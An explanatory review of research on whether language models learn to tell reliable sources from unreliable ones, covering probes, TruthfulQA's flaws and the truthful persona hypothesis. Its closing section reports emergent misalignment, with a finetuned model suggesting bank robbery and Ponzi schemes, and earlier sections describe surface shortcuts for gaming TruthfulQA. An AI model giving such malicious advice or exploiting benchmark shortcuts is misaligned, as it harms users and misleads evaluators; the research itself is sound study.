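# Whether language models learn to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones during pretraining

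## The question, and what learning about reliability would mean

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. Most of their training data comes from the web, where sources of very uneven accuracy contradict one another. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of COVID vaccines. The CDC, the US public health agency, states that most studies suggest the vaccines are safe, while InfoWars, a conspiracy site, states that DNA contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. Both claims are in the training data, with almost nothing there to indicate which is true. The question is whether a model trained on both also learns which outlet is more reliable.

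A *source* here is whoever or whatever produced a text, such as an author, an outlet or a website. In artificial experiments, it can be a tag that stands for one of these. A source's *reliability* is the share of its factual claims that are true. Its *credibility* is how reliable it appears from its name, style or reputation. For example, a fabricated study formatted like a medical journal article is credible but unreliable.

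The classic view, as Joshi and colleagues call it, is that a language model tends to repeat whichever statement is most frequent in its data, true or not. If so, its answer to the vaccine question would depend on how much each side had published, not on how reliable each side was. But Joshi and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's internal state whether a statement was true, which is hard to explain if models only track frequency.

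### How training works

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The developer splits a large collection of documents into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the network's parameters so that, given the tokens so far, it assigns high probability to the token that comes next. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data, so it is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so predicting a falsehood lowers it as much as predicting a fact equally well.

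Pretraining produces a *base model*, which will continue any text. Developers turn it into a *post-trained model*, such as a chat assistant, by *finetuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the training. This second stage adds little knowledge on at least one measure. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the post-trained model. Pretraining is therefore the natural place to look for anything a model has learned about its sources, even though most users only see a post-trained model.

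To find out what a model has learned, researchers often use a *linear probe*. They run texts through the model, record the activations of its internal units, and fit a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from those activations. If the classifier works on new texts, the activations carry information about that property, though the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers usually alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

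### Three abilities

People who ask whether a model "knows which sources to trust" may have any of three abilities in mind.

*Source recognition* means that the model's internal state varies with the kind of source it is processing. For example, its activations on a CDC page differ from those on an InfoWars page in a way that a probe can detect.

*Source-conditional prediction* means that the model continues a text as its apparent source would, whether or not the continuation is true. For example, it writes reassuringly about vaccines after a paragraph in the CDC's style and alarmingly after an InfoWars headline.

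*Source-weighted learning* means that training on a claim changes the model's later answers more when the claim comes from a source that has been accurate or useful. Suppose the CDC and a less reliable outlet publish articles tomorrow with opposite conclusions about a new drug, and a developer trains a model on both articles. If the model has this ability, it will tend to give the CDC's conclusion when a user later asks about the drug in a neutral setting.

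Recognition does not guarantee prediction, because a model can tell outlets apart by their punctuation, vocabulary and layout without having learned what either one claims about anything. Prediction does not guarantee source-weighted learning either. To mimic both outlets perfectly, a model must learn the InfoWars article as thoroughly as the CDC article, because it needs each one to predict what that outlet will publish next. Only source-weighted learning resembles what we ordinarily mean by a person learning whom to believe, and an experiment that demonstrates recognition or mimicry is not yet evidence for it.

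### A mixture of sources

A short formula describes an ideal model that recognises sources and imitates them:

P(answer | context) = sum over sources of P(source | context) × P(answer | source)

The context is everything in the text so far. The first factor is the probability that a given source wrote it, and the second is how often that source gives the answer in question. (Strictly the second factor should depend on the context as well, but the simpler form is enough here.)

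Suppose an encyclopedia supplies 30% of the training text on a topic and gives the true answer to some question 98% of the time. A forum supplies the other 70% and gives the true answer 40% of the time. If nothing in the context hints at the source, a model that matches these frequencies gives the true answer a probability of 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.40, or about 0.57.

If the question follows an opening that is ten times more likely in the encyclopedia than in the forum, Bayes' rule raises the odds in favour of the encyclopedia from 3:7 to 30:7. The probability of the encyclopedia is then 0.81, and the probability of the true answer rises to 0.87. If the opening is instead ten times more likely in the forum, the odds fall to 3:70, the probability of the encyclopedia is 0.04, and the probability of the true answer is 0.42.

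The model imitates each source well without ever favouring an answer because it is true. The arithmetic would be the same if the labels were swapped, so that the encyclopedia was the source that is wrong 98% of the time. Training would penalize a model that favoured true answers everywhere. If it gave the true answer a probability of 0.98 even in forum text, its average loss on this question there would be about 2.36 (in natural-log units), compared with 0.67 for a model that matched the forum's actual 40%.

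Such a model can still look truthful. If a developer has it output only its most probable answer, and only one false answer is in circulation, it gives the true answer whenever the encyclopedia's share of the probability exceeds about 17%. So a good score on factual questions is weak evidence that a model has any tendency towards truth beyond imitation.

The formula also helps show what source-weighted learning would add. In a strict mixture, a new encyclopedia article directly changes only the model's predictions for the encyclopedia. That change also shifts the answer to a question with no source cue, but in proportion to the encyclopedia's 30% share of the text, regardless of the encyclopedia's accuracy. Real networks are not strict mixtures. They use the same parameters for every source, so a claim learned from one source can carry over into answers given in another's style. Whether claims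 from accurate sources carry over more than others is an empirical question that the formula can't answer.

### Language models as models of agents

The best-known statement of the idea that a model infers an author and then writes as that author is the essay *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). Andreas argues that current models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations shape what the model generates, much as a writer's state of mind shapes what they write.

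Andreas's demonstration uses a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one author, and the article doesn't state the author's type. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them.

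The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but each document the network generated was consistent with some author. Of these documents, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type, and 36% only an O-type. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned, without labels, to recognize the source of a text and to condition its predictions on that source.

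Something similar can happen with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable well enough to predict positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Neither experiment involves reliability, though. No fact about the toy world makes the A-type authors right and the B-type authors wrong, or the reverse, so the network could not have learned which to trust. Andreas argues that if authors with incompatible beliefs wrote the training data, we should not expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition, only to represent the beliefs of whichever author it is currently modelling. He stresses that existing models do this unevenly, and that the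 case studies show only narrow aspects of belief and intention. Joshi and colleagues build on his account by hypothesizing that truthful authors in different fields share enough features to form a cluster, or *persona*, which a model can infer and imitate.

### TruthfulQA

Much of the research on this subject relies on one benchmark, *TruthfulQA*, so its construction matters. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed this one to catch what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have high likelihood on the training data. When GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, it had arguably learned its data too well. The paper distinguishes such answers from errors a model makes because it hasn't learned its data well enough, such as GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241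 × 123.

For TruthfulQA, Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They tested a first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without that filter. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, and they therefore also scored whether answers were informative.

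The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. With the standard prompt, GPT-3's share of truthful answers fell as the model got bigger, from 37.0% at 350 million parameters to 31.9% at 1.3 billion, 23.6% at 6.7 billion and 20.4% at 175 billion.

Part of that decline comes from the scoring rule, which counts uninformative answers as truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14.2% for the smallest model to 18.2% for the largest. But vague answers can't explain all of the decline, because larger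 models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where the score depends only on the probability they give to ready-made answers. And when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Both results fit the imitation account, in which models that are better at predicting web text are also better at predicting the myths it contains.

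The downward trend has since reversed. Lin and colleagues added an appendix on newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, whose multiple-choice scores rose again at the largest sizes. Anthropic's model had been trained to respond as if prompted for helpful and honest answers, and without that training its scores still fell with size. In 2025 an update to the benchmark, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, reported that scores now improve with scale even among base models, but left open whether this holds for free-form answers. Base models also scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which the update attributes to post-training that targets truthfulness.

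Post-training does not reliably improve TruthfulQA scores. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that multiple-choice accuracy on the benchmark fell by 25% on average after preference training in the models it covered. Higher scores are also hard to interpret. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability across dozens of models. In *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ji and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated because its questions have entered the training data, and they also found that some of its reference answers are wrong.

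In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, many of the wrong options paraphrase one another, so a test-taker can discard them or pick the odd one out without knowing the answer. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. In response, the 2025 update added a version with one true and one false answer per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the longer lists, which suggests that they had not been relying on this shortcut.

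In the new version, too, a model can often pick the true answer without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, finetuned a small model on the answer pairs with the questions hidden, and it picked the true answer 83% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In *Judging by the Cover*, by Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), a classifier reached 68.9% using only six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Negation was the most informative feature. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

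Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that neither result proves that a given model takes the shortcut when it can see the question. Namjoo and colleagues add that a negative reply is often correct because the questions are about misconceptions. This is also true when the model writes a free-form answer instead of choosing from options, since many of the questions contain a false presupposition, as Joshi and colleagues note. A model that has learned from finetuning to contradict the questioner will therefore score higher on TruthfulQA, whether or not it has learned anything about which sources are accurate.

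## How models sort text by domain, genre and origin without labels

The three types of author in Andreas's toy encyclopedia differed only in which propositions they believed. Real sources also differ in vocabulary, layout, subject and tone, so a model has many more cues to tell them apart. The evidence that models recognize sources is strong, and it goes back to models far smaller than today's. It is much less clear whether any of the distinctions they learn correspond to reliability.

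### Clusters in sentence representations

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether language models separate text by *domain* without being given domain labels. Researchers use the word loosely. According to *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), it typically covers any property of text that makes models transfer badly from one body of text to another, in practice genre, medium, style, topic or a mixture of these.

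Aharoni and Goldberg took 2,000 English sentences from each of five collections: film and television subtitles, documents from the European Medicines Agency, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals and interface text. They then did the following:

1. They ran each sentence through a pretrained model and averaged the last layer's activations over all its tokens, which gave one vector per sentence.
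2. They reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. They also ran the experiment without this step.
3. They fitted a *Gaussian mixture model*, which treats the vectors as draws from k bell-shaped clouds and estimates the size, centre and shape of each cloud.
4. They named each cloud after the collection that supplied most of its sentences, and counted how many of the 10,000 sentences came from the collection their cloud was named after.

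In symbols, the third step fits

density(vector) = sum over clusters of weight × Gaussian(vector; mean, covariance)

and the fourth computes the *purity* of the clustering:

purity = (1/N) × sum over clusters of (sentences from the cluster's most common collection)

where N is the total number of sentences. A cluster of 1,800 medical and 200 legal sentences, for example, contributes 1,800 to the sum. The names of the collections play no part until this last step, so neither the language model nor the clustering could have learned from them.

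The models included BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in words hidden from a passage, and GPT-2, which predicts the next token as today's chat models do. For comparison, Aharoni and Goldberg also used word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. These are some of the purity scores, in per cent:

| Model | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 15 clusters | 5 clusters, no PCA |
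|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.6 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 69.9 |
| GPT-2 | 70.3 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 37.8 |
| word2vec | 53.7 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 45.9 |

The table shows that vocabulary alone is enough to sort much of the text by domain, since word2vec reaches 73% with 15 clusters without using word order or context. GPT-2, the model in the table most like those this question is usually about, does worse than BERT and depends heavily on PCA. Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that this is because GPT-2 processes each token using only the words before it, whereas BERT uses the whole sentence.

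With five clusters, BERT wrongly grouped a subtitle line about a "high priest of the boars" with the Koran, and a line of EU legislation about viruses with the medical documents. It put the question "What is Avonex?", from a medical document, with the subtitles, which are full of questions and personal pronouns. Misplaced sentences were also shorter, averaging 11.6 tokens compared with 20.5 for the whole set, so they gave the model less information. Aharoni and Goldberg consider many of these assignments sensible, and argue that the collection a sentence comes from is too crude a definition of its domain. The clusters therefore reflect a sentence's topic and phrasing, and match its source only to the extent that sources differ in those respects.

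The clusters had a practical use in picking sentences from a large mixed pool to train a translation system for one domain. Aharoni and Goldberg finetuned a small version of BERT to distinguish 2,000 sample sentences of the domain from the rest of a pool of about 1.46 million, then kept the 500,000 sentences it ranked highest. In all five domains, this recovered more than 95% of the sentences that came from the domain. Translation systems trained on the selected sentences averaged 41.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 36.9 for a random selection and 40.2 for the whole pool. An older method that only counts short word sequences scored 40.9, so most of the benefit was available without a pretrained model.

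### Genre, subject and origin in larger models

Later studies mostly use probes instead of clustering. A probe is trained on labels, but the language model never sees them, so a successful probe still shows something the model learned in pretraining. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed only a handful of neurons at a time in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection assembled from distinct data sources. They probed for ten groups of features, one of which was the source a document came from. In the middle layers they found neurons that seem dedicated to a particular kind of text, such as Python code, though they caution that nobody can yet show conclusively that a neuron responds to only one thing.

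Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, probed the language model Mistral-7B for genre. On machine-written passages in five categories (instructions, explanation, speech, narrative and code), the best probe had an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. On real web pages in eight categories, including news reports, opinion, personal blogs and discussion, the best score was 0.71. The web result is the better guide to ordinary text, because the machine-written passages came from prompts designed to elicit their categories. The probes also beat identical probes on a copy of the network with random parameters, an important comparison because even an untrained network preserves much of the information about which words are in its input.

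Subject matter is also easy to recover from a model's activations. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave four generative models questions on mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities, and measured how widely the activations spread at every layer. The resulting curves separated by subject. The separation was largely unchanged in finetuned versions of two of the models, which suggests it comes from pretraining. Some of it may reflect question format, since several of the subject-specific test sets have their own layout and style of instruction. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports similar clusters among exam questions from a single benchmark, where format varies less.

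Like the clustering of 2020, sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations using only a few features at a time from a very large set. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), for example, at most 64 of 82,944 features are active for any token, and the researchers look for features that accompany recurring habits in generated books. *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features* (2025) uses such features to shift a model's output from one style of writing to another. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found one feature that responds to outlets such as Reuters and the BBC and another that responds to tabloids such as the *Enquirer*. Both features respond to the outlet's name, which is different from recognizing its unsigned prose.

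Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, finetuned a small language model to identify which dataset a passage came from, using the text alone. It was right 98% of the time on six sources that included Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Exchange, which is unsurprising given how different code looks from an encyclopedia. It was still right 75% of the time on three datasets that different teams had filtered from the same web crawl, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. When the task was to tell two of these three datasets apart, the classifier scored 88% and two machine learning researchers averaged 63%.

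Much of the signal came from superficial features such as formatting. Accuracy on the same two datasets fell from 87% to 72% when Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting, and to 66% when they had another model rewrite the passages without unnecessary formatting.

This classifier learned from labels, so its accuracy shows only that the cues are in the text. But Mansour and Heckel also found that models trained on a dataset reproduce its distinctive features in the text they generate, and that a model trained on several sources generates text from each in proportions that reflect its training data. The mixture formula predicts this for a model given no context. To keep one source's style through a whole passage, the model presumably also carries some information about the source from token to token.

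### Why a cluster need not track reliability

Any of the methods above can group a reliable source with an unreliable one. For example, two websites about migraine might both use clinical prose, give dosages and cite studies. The editors of one check every claim, while the editors of the other copy from press releases and often get the dosages wrong. The methods would still place the two sites close together, because they share a topic and a register (the style of language suited to a setting). The methods would also separate an encyclopedia entry that gives the correct maximum daily dose of a painkiller from a forum post that gives the same figure in lower case with two typos, because the two differ in register and layout.

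A classifier can appear to detect reliability when it detects only style or topic. Suppose that 50 of 100 health websites are careful and 50 are careless, and that 45 of the careful ones use formal language but only 10 of the careless ones do. A classifier that responds only to formality will label 85 of the 100 correctly, but it will mislabel the 10 careless sites that use formal language and the 5 careful ones that don't. The same can happen with topic if, say, the careless sites mostly sell supplements.

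In this example, formality is some evidence of accuracy, and a model would benefit from using it if it has no other information about a site. But recognizing formal writing is a different ability from recognizing accuracy, and it stops helping the model judge accuracy once careless sites also write formally.

### Predicting an outlet's factual rating

The studies that come closest to testing for reliability try to predict the ratings that professional fact-checkers give to news outlets. *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2018) used features of an outlet's articles, Wikipedia page, Twitter account, web address and traffic. *What Was Written vs. Who Read It* (2020) added vectors from the language model BERT, averaged over an outlet's articles.

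Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CrediBench*, applied the same idea to a much larger set of websites. They turned each site's text into a vector with a language model trained for that purpose, and fitted a small network to predict the site's credibility score, which summarizes six sets of expert ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. On websites outside the training set, the average error was 0.118, compared with 0.167 for predicting the average score for every site. So the text carries information about how experts rate a site. However, the ratings cover bias and transparency as well as accuracy, and these can show in a site's style or layout. Sites such as a hospital's and a supplement shop's also differ in topic and register as well as accuracy, so the result doesn't establish which of these the network used.

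The network may also learn patterns that are specific to one kind of bad site. Kondrup and colleagues trained a classifier on misinformation sites alone, using both text and hyperlinks, and tested it on a set that also included phishing and malware sites. It was right 47% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label.

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, finetuned RoBERTa to label news articles as reliable or unreliable, giving each article the rating of its outlet. When they split the articles at random between training and testing, accuracy was 96.9%. When they also shuffled the ratings among the outlets, so that "reliable" became an arbitrary tag, accuracy was still 95.0%. A model could therefore get nearly all of its original score by recognizing the outlet and remembering its label,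 with no notion of reliability. The high accuracy shows that RoBERTa can recognize sources, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model can detect careful reporting.

RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 80.4% on average when Zhou and colleagues tested it on outlets that were absent from training. Guessing would score 50%, so some of what it learned carried over to new outlets, but accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% depending on which outlets were held out. It did best on outlets that resembled training outlets with the same rating, which suggests that it relied on shared style or subject matter. The articles it classified correctly often had headlines about sport, while the ones it got wrong mostly had headlines about politics, where reliability matters more.

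*A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) warns of the same problem and recommends adversarial training, which discourages a model from relying on features that identify the outlet. The model may still rely on topic. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news on which DistilBERT, a small language model, scored almost perfectly after finetuning. When the mix of topics changed, DistilBERT's average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fake articles against real ones) fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. DistilBERT, the stronger model, had apparently learned more patterns specific to that collection.

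Another control keeps the style fixed and changes the facts. *SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for misinformation detection, reports a test on articles from Reuters and *The New York Times*. The researchers altered names, negated verbs and changed statistics in half of the articles, which made them inaccurate but left them reading like the originals. A neural classifier whose true training articles had all come from Reuters did no better than chance at identifying the altered ones. The classifier was not a pretrained language model, but the test shows that recognizing a source is very different from checking facts, because an altered Reuters article still looks like Reuters and a system that judged it by source alone would have no reason to reject it.

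A convincing test for a representation of reliability would match outlets for topic and register, hold out whole outlets, and compare the probe with simpler classifiers. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses part of this design to probe for authorship. It holds out whole groups of sources and compares its probes with classifiers given only short character and word sequences, surface statistics such as sentence length, or the model's input before any processing. If a probe for reliability still worked under the full design, it would most likely be relying on the claims themselves and whether they agree with what the model has learned elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's internal state revealed whether a statement was true. These suggest that models have some of the information needed for that comparison. To represent a source as reliable, a model would also have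 to connect its judgments about whether claims are true, across many documents, to whoever made the claims.

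## The truthful persona hypothesis and the experiments behind it

A model would need many documents from each source to judge it on its own record. Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that truthful sources resemble one another, so a model can instead group them and apply what it has learned about the group to sources or subjects it has seen little of. They count a text as truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts in the field accept. Their hypothesis covers only falsehoods that people have published, such as conspiracy theories, and not those a model makes up.

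### The hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues describe the training data as the result of two random draws:

source ~ p(source | persona)

text ~ p(text | source)

A persona is a distribution over sources, and each source has its own beliefs and style. The paper calls sources *agents*, after Andreas. For example, the BBC and *The New York Times* hold similar beliefs about vaccines and write in a similar style, so they probably belong to the same persona. InfoWars and the website Before It's News belong to another.

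The extra level matters because, as Joshi and colleagues assume, no source writes truthfully about everything. If the CDC has never published about astrology, a model that only represents each source separately can't use the CDC's style to help answer a question about horoscopes. If the model also groups the CDC with encyclopedias and science magazines, the CDC's style is evidence that the text comes from that group, and other members of the group have written about horoscopes.

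The hypothesis has two parts:

1. A language model infers from the context whether the text comes from a truthful or an untruthful group of sources, represents this in its activations, and writes accordingly.
2. It can do this only if the truthful sources in its training data really do share a persona, meaning that their texts have features in common.

### Predicting truthfulness from the question alone

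Joshi and colleagues tested the first part on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. They gave it the TruthfulQA questions and had an automatic judge label each answer as truthful or untruthful. They then trained linear probes to predict that label from Alpaca's activations on the question, before it generated any of the answer. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, over 20 random splits.

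The best probe, at layer 17, had an F1 score of about 65%, which is better than guessing. Probes on the instruction that precedes every question did no better than guessing, but scores rose towards the end of the question. A probe on the last token of the finished answer did only slightly better than one on the last token of the question.

The effect is modest. Joshi and colleagues report that their probes were at most about 70% accurate. In their finetuning test, Alpaca answered only 39% of questions truthfully, so a classifier that always predicted an untruthful answer would be right about 61% of the time.

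It is also unclear what the probe detects. Joshi and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with two questions, "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" and "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" A model is more likely to answer the first one falsely. This may be because the question resembles text from an untruthful source, as the hypothesis predicts, or because the model tends to accept whatever a question presupposes, without representing sources at all. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe probably picks up style or false presuppositions, and they didn't test whether altering the activations it uses would change the model's answers.

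The probe could also be relying on the topic of the question, since Alpaca may know more about some subjects than others. Joshi and colleagues tested the probe within each of the six largest TruthfulQA categories, and it beat guessing in five, so it probably doesn't rely on topic alone. However, it did much better on economics than on stereotypes, which they take as a hint that there may be several smaller clusters of truthful sources instead of one.

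Later work on truth probes also suggests that models represent truth partly through a general feature and partly through more specific ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. The probes transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all domains together restored good performance, so some general truth direction exists. But domain-specific directions changed the model's output more effectively.

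### Finetuning on true and false answers

If a model has a truthful persona, training it to answer some questions truthfully should make it more truthful on unrelated ones. Joshi and colleagues finetuned Alpaca on 80% of TruthfulQA, using either true or false answers, and tested it on the other 164 questions. They also tested it on 83 questions adapted from a set of misconceptions in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, after removing any that resembled TruthfulQA questions. As controls, they finetuned Alpaca on the same amount of data from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. These are the percentages of truthful answers, with 95% confidence intervals, rounded to whole numbers:

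| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 ± 7 | 32 ± 7 | 54 ± 11 |
| True TruthfulQA answers | 74 ± 7 | 58 ± 8 | 59 ± 11 |
| False TruthfulQA answers | 10 ± 5 | 7 ± 4 | 31 ± 10 |
| TriviaQA | 24 ± 7 | 15 ± 5 | 45 ± 11 |
| MS MARCO | 38 ± 7 | 21 ± 6 | 49 ± 11 |

Finetuning makes models much more truthful on TruthfulQA. When Joshi and colleagues left a whole group of categories out of the finetuning data, such as everything on health, law, economics and other specialized fields, truthfulness on that group still improved nearly as much. Finetuning on 20% of the questions worked as well as finetuning on 80%, and even 20 examples in the prompt, with no finetuning, produced a substantial gain. They argue that we should expect these results if finetuning selects a persona the model already has.

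The weak point is that Alpaca may simply have learned to contradict the questioner, which would raise its score on every category of TruthfulQA, including those it wasn't trained on. The BIG-bench questions were meant to rule this out, but training on true answers raised the score there only from 54% to 59%, well within the error bars. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, which is outside the error bars. So beyond TruthfulQA, there is good evidence that untruthfulness generalizes, but very little that truthfulness does.

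The controls are also inconclusive. Finetuning on TriviaQA, whose answers are also true, lowered truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 39% to 24%. Joshi and colleagues explain that trivia questions have no popular false answers, so training on them does little to make the model infer a truthful persona. But a model that had only learned to contradict misconceptions would show the same pattern, because ordinary trivia questions don't involve misconceptions.

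### The arithmetic experiment

The second part of the hypothesis is about the training data, which nobody can easily rearrange for a large model. Joshi and colleagues therefore trained small four-layer networks from scratch on artificial data. Each line is an equation with a tag for its source:

source | x op y = z

Every operator has a true and a false meaning. For example, if the true meaning of op is addition and the false one is subtraction, 3 op 2 is 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. A source that is truthful on an operator uses the true meaning with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and an untruthful source does so with a probability between 0 and 0.2.

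In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues used four sources and between 8 and 20 operators. In one version of the data, two sources were truthful on every operator and two on none. In the other, each source was truthful on a different set of operators, so no group was truthful in general. They trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the network's next answer would be true, and tested them on the other half. The probes scored higher when the data contained a truthful group, whatever the number of operators.

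Another experiment tested whether the network would extend a source's record to an operator on which it had never seen that source. There were seven sources, A to G, and four operators. The network saw A, B and C use all four, but it never saw D, E, F or G use the fourth. In this table, T means mostly truthful and U mostly untruthful:

| Operator | A, B, C with a truthful group | A, B, C without one | D | E | F | G |
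|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T, T, U | T, U, U | U | U | U | T |
| 2 | T, T, U | T, U, T | U | U | T | T |
| 3 | T, T, U | U, T, U | U | T | T | T |
| 4 | T, T, U | U, T, T | unseen | unseen | unseen | unseen |

When A and B formed a truthful group, the probability the network gave to the true answer on the fourth operator rose steadily from D to G. Without that group there was no consistent trend, and the network answered untruthfully for G even though all of G's answers in training had been true. Joshi and colleagues point out that the source most similar to G in that version is A, which agrees with G on operators 1 and 2 but is untruthful on operator 4.

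This is good evidence that a network can group sources by their past agreement and use the group to predict what a source will say on a new subject. But, as in Andreas's toy encyclopedia, the result doesn't depend on which sources are truthful. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of an operator to call true, and they made the true and false meanings about equally hard to compute. The network has learned that A, B and G agree with each other, but it has no way to tell that they are right.

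True statements may tend to appear together in real text (the truth co-occurrence hypothesis), which could help a model distinguish them from false ones. Joshi and colleagues suggest that labels on fact-checking websites could also help. They leave open whether truth is simpler to model than falsehood in real text.

They also acknowledge that their setup makes grouping sources easier than it would be on the web. Each equation starts with an explicit source tag, whereas a language model usually has to infer the source from the text. The truthful sources also agree on nearly every operator, while real experts often disagree. They don't identify the feature that truthful sources share in either the Alpaca or the arithmetic experiments. They therefore claim only that some possibly superficial feature lets models group truthful sources, not that models have robustly learned what truth is.

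### Both answers, then a choice

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the network infers the persona first and then computes one answer, or computes both answers and then selects one. They trained one set of probes to recover the true answer from the network's activations and another to recover the false answer, and tested them on the fourth operator. For source D, the least truthful, the probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false answer 96% of the time, compared with 100% and 79% for G, the most truthful. Control probes trained to recover the result of an unrelated operation scored at most 48% for true meanings and 25% for false ones.

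So the network appears to compute both answers for every source, then output the one that fits that source. If large models do the same, finetuning could make them more truthful by changing which answer they select, without teaching them any facts. That would explain why Alpaca needed so few examples. Joshi and colleagues leave testing this on larger models to future work.

### Wrong advice that spreads to other subjects

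The strongest evidence that finetuning can select a persona comes from training models to behave badly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on code with deliberate security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that finetuning on wrong advice has the same effect.

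Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Finetuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, while finetuning it on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

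Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suggest that this training uses a representation the model already has.

To find that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text and looked for features that became more active after finetuning on wrong answers. They then added or subtracted these features to see which changed the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Several others respond to sarcasm and satire, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Adding these features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made misaligned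 models behave better.

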